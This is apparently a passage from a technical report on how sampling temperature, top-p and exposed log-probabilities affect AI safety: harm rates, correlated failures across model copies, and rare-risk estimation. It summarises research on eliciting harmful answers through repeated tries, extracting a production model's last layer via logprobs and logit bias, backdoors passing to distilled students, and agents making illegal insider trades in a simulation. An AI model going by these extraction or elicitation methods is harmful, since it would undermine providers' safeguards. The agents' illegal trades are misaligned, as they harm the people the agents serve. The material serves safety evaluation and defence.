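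Judges also differ. Larsen had two judges label about 35,000 answers from two models. One found full compliance in 5.6% of them and the other in 8.3%. That gap of 2.7 percentage points is larger than the 2.1-point temperature effect in Broadwater's first test.

A judge is a language model too, so its temperature can make its labels inconsistent. Larsen's main judge ran at temperature 1 and sometimes labeled identical text differently. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this happened on 9 of the 154 requests where all five answers at temperature 0 matched exactly. The judge therefore caused some of the instability at temperature 0, and rounding differences, which can change even a greedy answer, caused some as well. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers on 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B on only 18%.

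Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, varied the temperatures of the tested model and the judge separately. They tested four automated methods of getting past safety training on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Raising the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the measured success rates by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The judge's temperature mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut one method's measured success rate from 86% to 32% when a success required ten harmful verdicts in a row. The figures are rough because the test set had only ten prompts, but they show that scoring can easily hide an effect of the model's temperature.

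The mix of prompts may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Larsen's models complied with about 46% of requests for copyrighted text, and 89% of those requests had unstable outcomes. None of the 15 requests about self-harm had unstable outcomes. By the odds formula, temperature barely changes the probability of an outcome that is close to even, but it can change the probability of a rare one a hundredfold. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore show a smaller effect than one of requests that the model almost always refuses.

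Lowering the temperature may not protect against prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, because when such a prompt succeeds, the harmful answer may already be the most likely one. This would fit the results of *Strong but Brittle* (2025), which tested attacks on models that reason about safety before they answer. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1.6 had only a marginal effect on how often the attacks succeeded.

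Finally, some studies used filters that remove the rare failures temperature would otherwise reveal. Fraser and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with min-p, which they set to discard any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. In the two-token example, this deletes the 1% branch, so raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 would not change the outcome. Larsen used no filter, and Howard and colleagues used the developers' recommended filters for most models. Two studies can therefore report the same temperature but sample from very different sets of tokens.

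### What a fixed temperature of 1 rules out

Some providers now fix the temperature at 1, which rules out the high temperatures where refusals weaken most. In the two-token example, a customer can no longer raise the model's chance of complying from 1% to 9.1% by setting the temperature to 2. This protection against misuse is limited because the customer can ask again. Ten independent draws at temperature 1 have a 9.6% chance of producing the harmful answer at least once, slightly more than one draw at temperature 2. Limits on repeated requests would address that.

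It also rules out low temperatures, which matters more to a customer who is trying to avoid accidents. If a business receives 100,000 requests, each with a 1% chance of a harmful answer at temperature 1, it should expect about 1,000 harmful answers at that temperature and about 10 at 0.5. The measured benefit is proportionally smaller. With the model in Broadwater's first test, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would avoid about 2,100 failures in 100,000 answers and leave about 5,500.

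When a model's most likely answer is harmful, greedy decoding always produces it. Fixing the temperature at 1 lets the model give other answers too, which can matter when many copies receive the same request. But if an API never accepted temperatures above 1, fixing the temperature at 1 removes only the lower settings. This adds no protection against high-temperature sampling, and customers can no longer lower the temperature to suppress rare failures.

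If the provider fixes top-p at its default, the customer also can't lower it to suppress harmful outputs. A default of 1 keeps every token, and even a default of 0.99 keeps a token with a probability of 2%. The customer can still screen the answers with a separate program, but can't stop the decoder from sampling harmful ones.

A provider could protect refusals without fixing the temperature. Howard and colleagues propose starting with a short greedy draft. If the draft begins like a refusal, the decoder completes and returns it. Otherwise, the decoder discards the draft and samples an answer at the temperature the customer chose. At a temperature of 2, this method preserved 98.3% of the refusals produced by greedy decoding, compared with 91.9% without it. Typical response times rose by 2% to 4% on prompts that the models did not refuse. The method can't help with harmful requests that the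 model grants under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

Very little of this evidence covers the frontier reasoning models on which providers have fixed the temperature. Larsen's largest model had 12 billion parameters, and Howard and colleagues turned off thinking in the models that offered it. *Strong but Brittle* covers reasoning, but it measured deliberate attacks rather than ordinary use. Broadwater's second test included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among its four models, but this open-weight reasoning model is much smaller than the company's frontier models.

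Results from models that answer immediately may not apply to reasoning models, which can sample thousands of tokens before they begin to refuse or comply. A higher temperature could steer the reasoning away from a refusal, but the extra reasoning also gives the model a chance to correct a mistake. The odds formula doesn't show which effect is stronger. Measuring this would require running the same model at several temperatures, which only the provider can do if a hosted model's temperature is fixed.

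## How decoding settings change whether copies fail together

An average harm rate doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. The difference matters when many copies of a model receive the same input, such as a thousand email assistants reading the same newsletter.

### A formula for the correlation

A situation, x, is everything a copy receives before it answers, including the company's instructions, the user's request and any documents. Each situation has its own harm rate, q(x), which depends on the decoding settings. The mean of q(x) over all situations is m.

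Suppose two copies in the same situation draw their answers independently, like two people rolling identically loaded dice. Both fail with probability q(x)², so across all situations the joint failure rate is the mean of q(x)². If failures had nothing to do with the situation, the joint rate would be only m². The excess, the mean of q(x)² minus m², is the variance of q(x). For a given mean, the variance can be at most m(1 − m). Dividing by this maximum gives the correlation between the two copies:

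correlation = Var(q(x)) ÷ ( m × (1 − m) )

The correlation is 0 when every situation has the same harm rate, because one copy's failure then gives no information about the other. It is 1 when every situation has a harm rate of either 0 or 1. Ideal greedy decoding always produces the second case, since the same input always leads to the same answer. (If the model never fails, or always fails, the formula divides by zero and the correlation is undefined.)

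In practice, servers are not fully deterministic at temperature 0, although *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, notes that the remaining variation is limited to items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability.

### One example at four temperatures

In a variant of the earlier invented example with 100 kinds of request, the model runs at temperature 1 and fails 1% of the time in ordinary situations, instead of 2%. These situations make up 99% of the total. In the other 1%, something in the input misleads the model, and it still fails 60% of the time. Each answer is a single choice between a harmful and a harmless option, so the odds formula gives the failure rates at other temperatures.

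| Temperature | Harm rate, ordinary | Harm rate, misleading | Mean harm rate | Two copies both fail | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 55% | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.02 |

The correlation falls steadily as the temperature rises, but the mean harm rate is lower at 0.5 than at 0. Two copies both fail slightly more often at a temperature of 2 than at 0 (greedy decoding), even though the correlation is lower, because failures are so common at 2. With three copies, all three fail less often at 2 (0.24% of the time) than at 0 (1%).

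Top-p also affects whether copies fail together. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 removes the harmful option in ordinary situations but leaves it with a 60% probability in misleading ones. The mean harm rate drops to 0.6%, lower than in any row of the table, but the correlation rises from 0.22 to 0.60 because the filter removes the scattered failures and keeps the shared ones.

If 1,000 copies face the same ordinary situation, none fails under greedy decoding, and about 10 fail at temperature 1, usually between 4 and 16. If they face the same misleading situation, all 1,000 fail under greedy decoding, and about 600 fail at temperature 1, usually between 570 and 630.

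These counts assume that all the copies face the same situation. If 1,000 greedy copies each face a different, randomly chosen situation, about 10 fail, and a mass failure is practically impossible. So the correlation matters most for inputs that reach many copies at once, such as a widely shared web page or a standard instruction.

### One harmful output or many

Some harms require only one bad output. A wrong dose can injure a patient whatever the other copies answer, so the expected damage depends on the mean harm rate and not on the correlation between copies. In the example, greedy decoding has the lower rate, at 1.0% against 1.6% for temperature 1. As before, temperature 1 becomes better if more than about 2.4% of situations are misleading.

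Other harms occur only when many copies fail at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies controls the charging of one electric car in the same district, and all receive the same misleading notice about the power supply. Ten cars charging at the wrong moment make no difference to the grid. With sampling at temperature 1, about 400 fewer cars start charging at the wrong moment than with greedy decoding. If it takes 800 cars to overload the local grid, sampling almost certainly prevents the overload that greedy decoding would cause. If it takes 500, the grid overloads under either setting.

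Copies that check each other's work raise a similar problem. Suppose five copies review software with a hidden flaw, and each independently has a 60% chance of missing it at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, all five miss the flaw and it always gets through. At temperature 1, it gets through only 7.8% of the time if one objection is enough to stop the release, but 68% of the time if the majority decides. Adding reviewers makes a majority vote worse, because the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, which is also what greedy decoding gives.

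There is a reasonable argument for preferring correlated failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically, and they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. An operator who knows that a model mishandles a certain kind of notice can keep such notices away from it. But this argument depends on someone having already found the failure. Until then, a failure under greedy decoding is unexpected even though it is perfectly repeatable.

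### What tests and monitoring notice

Testers can easily find failures that occur at a steady low rate. If misleading situations are rarer, at one in 10,000, and testers try 1,000 randomly chosen situations once each, they should see about ten failures at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, they have a 9.5% chance of seeing any failure, because their sample has to include a misleading situation, so most such tests would find no failures in a model whose copies can still all fail at once.

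However, sampling doesn't make the dangerous situation any easier to find, and when testers do hit it, the model gives a harmless answer 40% of the time. If the model does fail, the failure looks like the ten others. Repeating each failed test helps tell them apart. In ten repeats, a situation with a harm rate of 1% will usually produce no further failures, while one with a harm rate of 60% will produce about six.

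Testers also learn more about a situation from one greedy test than from one sampled test. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared a single answer per request with the majority verdict over five seeds. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Testers with a fixed budget can therefore cover more situations under greedy decoding, as long as customers will also run the model greedily.

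Monitoring after release can miss the same failures. If a provider checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers a day and a model using sampling fails 1% of the time, engineers see about ten failures a day and can tell whether a fix has worked. With greedy decoding, the same model might show no failures for months. When a misleading input does arrive, the failure is obvious because every copy makes the same mistake, but a daily check could come hours after the damage.

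### Repeated tries

A person who sends one request 1,000 times is in effect running 1,000 copies in the same situation, and may need only one of them to fail. If each try fails independently with probability q, the probability that at least one of n tries fails is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Even if q is only 1%, 1,000 tries will almost certainly produce a harmful answer. Under ideal greedy decoding, every try returns the same text, so 1,000 tries are no more likely to produce a harmful answer than one.

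Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using 100 undisguised harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one answer from Llama 3.1 8B counted as harmful.

| Tries | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | – | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | – | 44% | 56% |
| 1,000 | – | 61% | 71% |

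Greedy decoding did worse than sampling on a single try, but sampling did far worse over 1,000 tries. The researchers gave no greedy results beyond the first try. Rounding differences can change some greedy answers, so the figure for 1,000 greedy tries might be somewhat above 16%, but it probably wouldn't grow as the sampled figures do.

The gap on one try is weak evidence. Across all the experiments, greedy answers succeeded 16.4% of the time and single samples 14.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The rates themselves are also uncertain. When two people checked answers that the judge model had called harmful, they agreed on 59% of the greedy ones and 54% of those from runs in which the judge had flagged only one of many samples. False alarms add up over 1,000 tries, so 71% is probably too high.

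The growth is slower than it would be if all requests were equally likely to get a harmful answer. If every request had a 12% chance of one, ten tries would produce a harmful answer for 72% of requests, not 31%. So the model must fail often on some requests and almost never on others, and this variance in q(x) also makes copies fail together.

Repeated attempts worked less well on other models. At temperature 1, the attack success rate against a version of Llama 3 8B with a defence against attacks on its safety training rose from 1% with one try to 13% with 1,000. For Llama 3.1 8B, success over 1,000 tries peaked near a temperature of 1 and dropped sharply above it, as the answers became incoherent. On that model, at least, fixing the temperature at 1 would not deter a user willing to try many times.

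Larsen's data are consistent with this. Among 454 combinations of request and model that produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 samples, the median number of tries needed to get one was two. This figure excludes most requests with compliance rates well below one in 20, for which a user would need many more tries.

### How often copies agree on agent tasks

Agents are models that act over many steps, for instance by searching the web or editing files. Several groups have run the same agent repeatedly on the same task, which in effect tests copies of one model in the same situation. Nearly all of these groups recorded whether the agent succeeded but not whether it caused harm.

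In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, this is essentially the correlation defined above. They ran each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, 64 times. Depending on the difficulty level, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.77 for GPT-5 and 0.30 to 0.66 for GPT-4o.

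OpenAI accepts only a temperature of 1 for GPT-5, but copies of the model were strongly correlated even at that setting. Harmful failures could be correlated differently, and a benchmark designed to mix easy and hard questions is almost bound to produce a high correlation. On another benchmark, FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts, the correlation was only 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for GPT-4o when both models had web search.

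Two more studies show the same clustering more directly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. The table compares their results with those expected from independent runs at the same success rate.

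| Agent | Success per run | All runs succeed (if independent) | All runs fail (if independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, T = 1, five runs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 34% | 15.5% (0.5%) | 47% (12%) |
| Devstral-2, T = 0.2, five runs (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 64% | 49% (10%) | 24% (0.6%) |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, T = 1, ten runs (Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues) | 58% | 36% (0.4%) | 22% (0.02%) |

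In every row, the runs fail together far more often than they would by chance. On many tasks, though, the outcome varies between runs. The GPT-5 agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of tasks.

Temperature 0 didn't make these agents' runs identical. In the coding study, Devstral-2 ran on a hosted API and, with one of the two agent programs, solved 35% of the tasks per run at temperature 0. Five identical runs would together have solved the same 35%, but the actual runs solved about 60%, compared with 89% for fully independent runs.

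Small differences between runs grow over a long task. With DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically produced their first different token at position 5 at temperature 1 and at position 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in a run. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens, then phrased their next step differently and searched different parts of the code. One fixed the bug, and the other put its change in the wrong place and broke the program.

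Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three open-weight agents at temperature 0 on software that avoids the rounding differences caused by batching. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded in 29% of its runs but solved only 20.5% of the tasks in all three attempts. The remaining variation probably came from the computers the agents were using, where small changes on the screen can lead to different actions. After a few steps, the copies are no longer in the same situation, so even perfect greedy decoding can't keep their correlation at 1.

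Someone who judges copies by the wording of their messages can greatly overestimate how independently they act. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks at temperature 1. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons, but the sequences of tools the agents used had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

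Only one of the agent studies measures how often models make a harmful choice at different temperatures. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) placed models in a simulated job where they could trade on inside information, and drew 300 answers at each temperature from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade 5.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade between 59% and 76% of the time at every temperature, and its rate fell slightly as the temperature rose.

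None of these three had a harm rate of exactly 0 or 1 at temperature 0, although ideal greedy decoding would produce one or the other. Two copies of DeepSeek V3.1 would have made the same choice about 90% of the time at temperature 0 and about half the time at 0.6. Lowering the temperature made its copies agree more and also reduced harm, because the model's usual choice was harmless. Mistral Small's usual choice was harmful at every setting.

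Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b never made the trade at any temperature. The scenario comes from a published study, so these models may have learned to recognise it. All of GPT-5's answers may also have come from temperature 1, because of OpenAI's restriction on the model. The experiment covers a single situation, so it gives only one value of q(x) for each model and temperature, and calculating a correlation requires many.

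Simpler tests give the clearest evidence that temperature itself reduces agreement. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), nine small models answered multiple-choice questions repeatedly. They answered 69% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, 46% at 0.7 and 32% at 1. Consistency was in the upper 90s for medium-sized models, so the effect may be smaller for the models that large providers serve.

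Agents can also influence each other, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared agents that chose songs under the influence of other agents' choices with agents that chose alone. In seven of eight models, herding was slightly stronger at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), two models' tendency to adopt the majority opinion barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5. Changing the temperature within these ranges would do little to stop failures from spreading between copies.

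### What a provider's choice changes

A provider that fixes the temperature at 1 stops its customers from running identical greedy copies. In the invented example, that lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.22 and raises the mean harm rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. The change may be smaller in practice, since greedy decoding on a hosted model doesn't produce identical copies. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated a test five times on ten hosted models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one set to temperature 0, and its answers matched across runs no more often than those of the nine models that offer no temperature control. However, the test focused on the range where each model's answers go from right to wrong, so near-ties were probably common.

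Customers can partly undo the rule for a yes-or-no decision by drawing 11 answers at temperature 1 and taking the most common one. In an ordinary situation from the example, this practically eliminates the harmful answer. In a misleading one, it raises the chance of the harmful answer from 60% to 75%, and 101 draws raise it to about 98%. Voting over many samples gives nearly the same pattern of failures as greedy decoding, at many times the cost.

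Copies of a model share its weights at any temperature. Copies within one product usually share instructions too, and the exact wording matters a great deal. When Libert and colleagues rephrased their scenarios without changing any morally relevant detail, the rate at which a model chose a given action shifted by up to 99 percentage points. These tests used a temperature of 0.7, so the effect persisted despite random sampling. An unlucky phrase in a product's standard instructions could raise the harm rate of every copy that receives it.

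This suggests that a company could also make copies less alike by giving them differently worded instructions, which it can do whatever temperature the provider imposes. Libert and colleagues didn't test this as a safeguard. If the original wording happened to be one of the safer ones, replacing it with a mixture would lower the correlation but raise the average harm rate.

Central control can also make copies fail together, because a provider's change to a default or a model can reach every customer at once. Anthropic's new top-p default in May 2025, for example, applied to all its models. If customers can choose their own settings, a bad default affects only those who keep it. A bad setting they can't change affects all of them, though the provider can correct it for everyone just as quickly.

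A provider can limit the damage by first releasing a change to a small share of its traffic. Suppose an update creates a new misleading situation with a harm rate of 60%, and 1,000 copies meet it on the same day. If all of them run the updated model, about 600 fail. If only 1% do, about six fail, and the provider may notice the problem before updating the other 990.

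## What log-probabilities reveal and what hiding them achieves

A sampled answer shows only which tokens the decoder drew, while logprobs also show what else it might have drawn. In the refund example, a customer who sees the assistant look up the order can't tell whether it would ever deny the refund instead. With logprobs, the same response would also show that denial had a probability of 1.9%.

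The same request can also be used to calculate probabilities at other temperatures. APIs usually report logprobs for a temperature of 1, and dividing them by another temperature and renormalizing gives the probabilities at that temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for questions that a model answers with a rating from 0 to 5. Estimating the probabilities by sampling instead took 50 repetitions of each question.

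### The price of recovering a probability

A customer who can't see logprobs can repeat a request and count the answers. If a token has probability p, its share of n draws typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), the standard error. Setting this equal to a tenth of p and solving for n gives:

n = (1 − p) ÷ (0.01 × p)

Estimating a probability of 20% takes 400 draws, estimating one of 1% takes 9,900, and estimating one in a million takes about 100 million. With that many draws, the estimate falls within a tenth of the true value about two times in three. Raising that to 95% takes nearly four times as many draws.

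Showing that a behaviour is rare takes fewer samples than measuring how rare it is. If a model misbehaves once in a million answers on average, it has about a 5% chance of giving 3 million answers without misbehaving. A tester therefore needs about 3 million samples with no misbehaviour to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

Hiding logprobs makes probabilities more expensive to learn but doesn't keep them secret, because users can still estimate them by sampling many answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) calculate costs at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those prices, 9,900 one-token answers to a 1,000-token prompt cost about $30, while one request with logprobs costs 0.3 cents. Three million answers of 300 tokens each would cost $10,800 for the output alone.

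Some purposes need far fewer samples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, which requires only a rough ranking of token probabilities. Up to 16 samples per passage gave a ranking close to the true one.

The other settings a provider offers also affect how hard it is to recover hidden logprobs. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a customer with logit bias and greedy decoding can halve the range of possible values for a token's logprob with each request. Ten halvings shrink a range of 100 to about 0.1, which fixes the odds between two tokens to within about 10%. Hiding logprobs therefore achieves little if logit bias and greedy decoding remain available. A top-p filter makes recovery harder, because the tokens it removes never appear in the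 samples, however many the customer draws.

Visible logprobs can also let customers get around a fixed temperature. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) points out that anyone who can obtain the logits after any text can draw the next token themselves, add it to the text and repeat. They could do this at any temperature. A customer with only prefilling and the top 20 logprobs could do nearly the same by making one request per token. A provider that wants to enforce a fixed temperature would have to restrict logprobs, prefilling or both.

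### What hiding them leaves unchanged

Hiding log-probabilities doesn't change how outputs are sampled, so it affects neither how often ordinary samples are harmful nor the correlation between copies. It directly affects only people who search for particular outputs, copy the model or measure its behaviour.

Someone searching for inputs that make a chosen output more likely can use logprobs to see whether a change to the input raised that output's probability, even if the model never produces it.

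### How logprobs exposed part of production models

Logprobs can also reveal some of a model's parameters. Just before computing its logits, a model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer holds d weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the token's matching weight and adds the results.

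The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden state of one number, h. If the tokens' weights are 2, 1 and −1, their logits are always 2h, h and −h. Anyone who knows the weights and learns that the first logit is 6 can work out that the others are 3 and −3. Every set of three logits lies on one line. In a real model, the logits might lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space. Logprobs have nearly the same structure, since they differ from the logits only by an amount that is the same for every token.

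An outsider can use this to find d by collecting complete sets of logits for many prompts and counting how many sets it takes before every new one is a combination of earlier ones. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports a count of about 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a hidden size of 2,048. The same data reveal the weights of the last layer, apart from an unknown linear transformation.

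With OpenAI's permission, they applied the method to several of its production models. Extracting the last layer cost about $4 for the ada model and $12 for babbage, and revealed hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about $200, and they estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000. For a later version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the corresponding costs were $800 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the sizes were correct but asked them not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

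The last layer is a small part of a model, with about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters (0.4%) in Meta's LLaMA 65B. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to other layers.

OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens, so both groups used logit bias to bring other tokens into the list. Carlini and colleagues found the attack about ten times cheaper when one request could use both logit bias and logprobs. Without logprobs, their most precise method needed 3.7 requests per logit instead of 0.25. Their suggested defences included refusing requests that combine the two options, adding noise and removing logit bias. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

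Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do better not to fix the leak, because the part of the space that a model's outputs fill identifies the model like a signature. Customers could use it to check which model an API is really serving.

Later theory suggests that complete logits could reveal much more than one layer. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) study a similar structure across whole sequences of text and prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a close approximation of any model with this structure from its logits. However, commercial APIs return at most a short list of logprobs. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the tokens outside the top 20 held 17.6% of the probability on average in a small maths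 model.

### What logprobs add to distillation

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its parameters, because distillation uses only the model's outputs. If the original model (the teacher) provides its probabilities, the copy (the student) can learn to match all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if only text is available, the target at each step shrinks to the one token that the teacher sampled. The student can still learn the other options, but it needs more samples to do so.

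Text alone can transfer most of a skill. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on school maths problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then used it as a teacher for a copy of the original model. Lists of the most likely tokens transferred 12% of the improvement, complete logits transferred 56%, and the teacher's written solutions transferred 96%.

The comparison may understate how much a student could learn from logprobs. The first two students were trained only on the teacher's predictions over the text of the problems, not on its worked solutions. A customer who receives logprobs with each answer would have both the solution and the probabilities. Still, the result suggests that providers protect more by hiding a model's working than by hiding its logprobs.

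*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compared the two kinds of target more directly. The teacher had examples of past experience in its prompt, and the student was trained to match it without them. On average, the student gained 84.2% of the teacher's advantage when trained on sampled tokens and 82.0% when trained on full distributions.

Probabilities mattered more in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), which studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Students that learned only from a Qwen teacher's text picked up its backdoor 77% as strongly as students that learned from its logits. For a Llama teacher, the figure was 49%. Hiding the logits would therefore have weakened the backdoor in the students but not prevented them from learning it.

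Hiding logprobs also blocks on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and the teacher model's probability for each token serves as feedback. A text-only API doesn't score text that the student wrote, so it can't supply this feedback. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) calls on-policy distillation a standard part of training after the initial stage.

Developers can distill a model without its log-probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *SODA* (2026) both present methods that need only the teacher's text, and *SODA* describes text-only access as the practical reality for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude. A provider could instead distort the scores it returns to suspected copiers, as *Caliber* (2026) proposes. *Caliber* acknowledges that a provider can't reliably tell copying from legitimate heavy use, so some honest customers would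 get distorted scores.

### Estimating rare harmful behaviour

Safety evaluators need probabilities because measuring rare events by ordinary sampling takes too long. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave each of five open-weight models 313 undisguised harmful requests. For each request, they drew one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1, or more than 3 million samples per model. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

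| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then estimated the same risks with importance sampling. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. To correct for the difference, they weighted each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the altered model's probability. Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them than the altered one. The estimated risk is 100 ÷ 500 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000.

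This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to match its results. But it requires the probability of every answer under both versions and the ability to alter the model. A provider can do this with its own model, and anyone can do it with open weights, but the customer of a hosted model can't.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing. A test with 1,000 requests may produce no harmful answers, but some requests will come closer to producing one than others. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful output for each request and studied how the highest probability grew with the number of requests.

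Jones and colleagues assume that −log(−log p), where p is the probability of a harmful output for the riskiest request in a set, rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then predicts about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

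For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. This method misses every other wording of the same information. In a more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, at least a million in total, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts in this test correctly predicted whether any request would have more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer.

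The cheaper version would not have worked with an API that returns logprobs only for the model's own answers, because the evaluators had to score text they had chosen. OpenAI once returned logprobs for text in the prompt but had removed that option by 2024, according to Carlini and colleagues.

Even full access has not made very rare failures easy to measure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and measuring them took about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. Wu and Hilton then compared methods that used only 65,536 runs of the model. The best ones searched for inputs that triggered the token and corrected their estimates for the bias this introduced. Methods that extrapolated from the model's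 internal activations did less well but still beat ordinary sampling.

The models in this study had at most four layers, and each behaviour was a single token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved the estimates but also used very small models. It found that the best method depends on how serious each kind of error is. When missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, a method that tends to overestimate can be better.

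Evaluators without log-probabilities can estimate how rare an event is by breaking it into more common steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this by concentrating on prompts that produce increasingly severe behaviour. Suppose one prompt in ten gets a slightly rude reply, one in ten of those gets a ruder one, and so on for six steps. The probability of reaching the last step is one in a million. Estimating each step to within 10% takes 900 draws, or 5,400 for all six, and the final estimate has an error of about 25%. Ordinary sampling would need about 17 million draws for the same precision.

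That calculation is a best case because it assumes that evaluators can easily find new, independent prompts at each step. Evaluators also need a way to grade severity, and if a model jumps straight from polite to dangerous responses, there are no intermediate steps to count.

### Judging confidence in an answer

Customers can use log-probabilities to decide which answers to trust. A model that sorts insurance claims might answer "approve" with a probability of 99% for one claim and 51% for another. The text is the same, but a person should check the second answer.

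Such a check would catch every harmful answer in the earlier example at temperature 1, where the harmful option has a probability of 1% in ordinary situations and 60% in the 1% of situations that are misleading. Suppose the customer sends every answer with a probability below 90% to a person for review. Only the harmless answers in ordinary situations, which have a probability of 99%, pass without review. The person reviews about 2% of all answers, and the harm rate falls from 1.6% to zero if they make no mistakes.

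The check would also stop copies of the model from failing together, so hiding logprobs can remove a safeguard against correlated failures even though it doesn't change the correlation. A customer could replace the check by asking the model ten times and looking for disagreement, at ten times the cost. Neither check helps when the model is confidently wrong, because a harmful option with a probability of 99% would pass.

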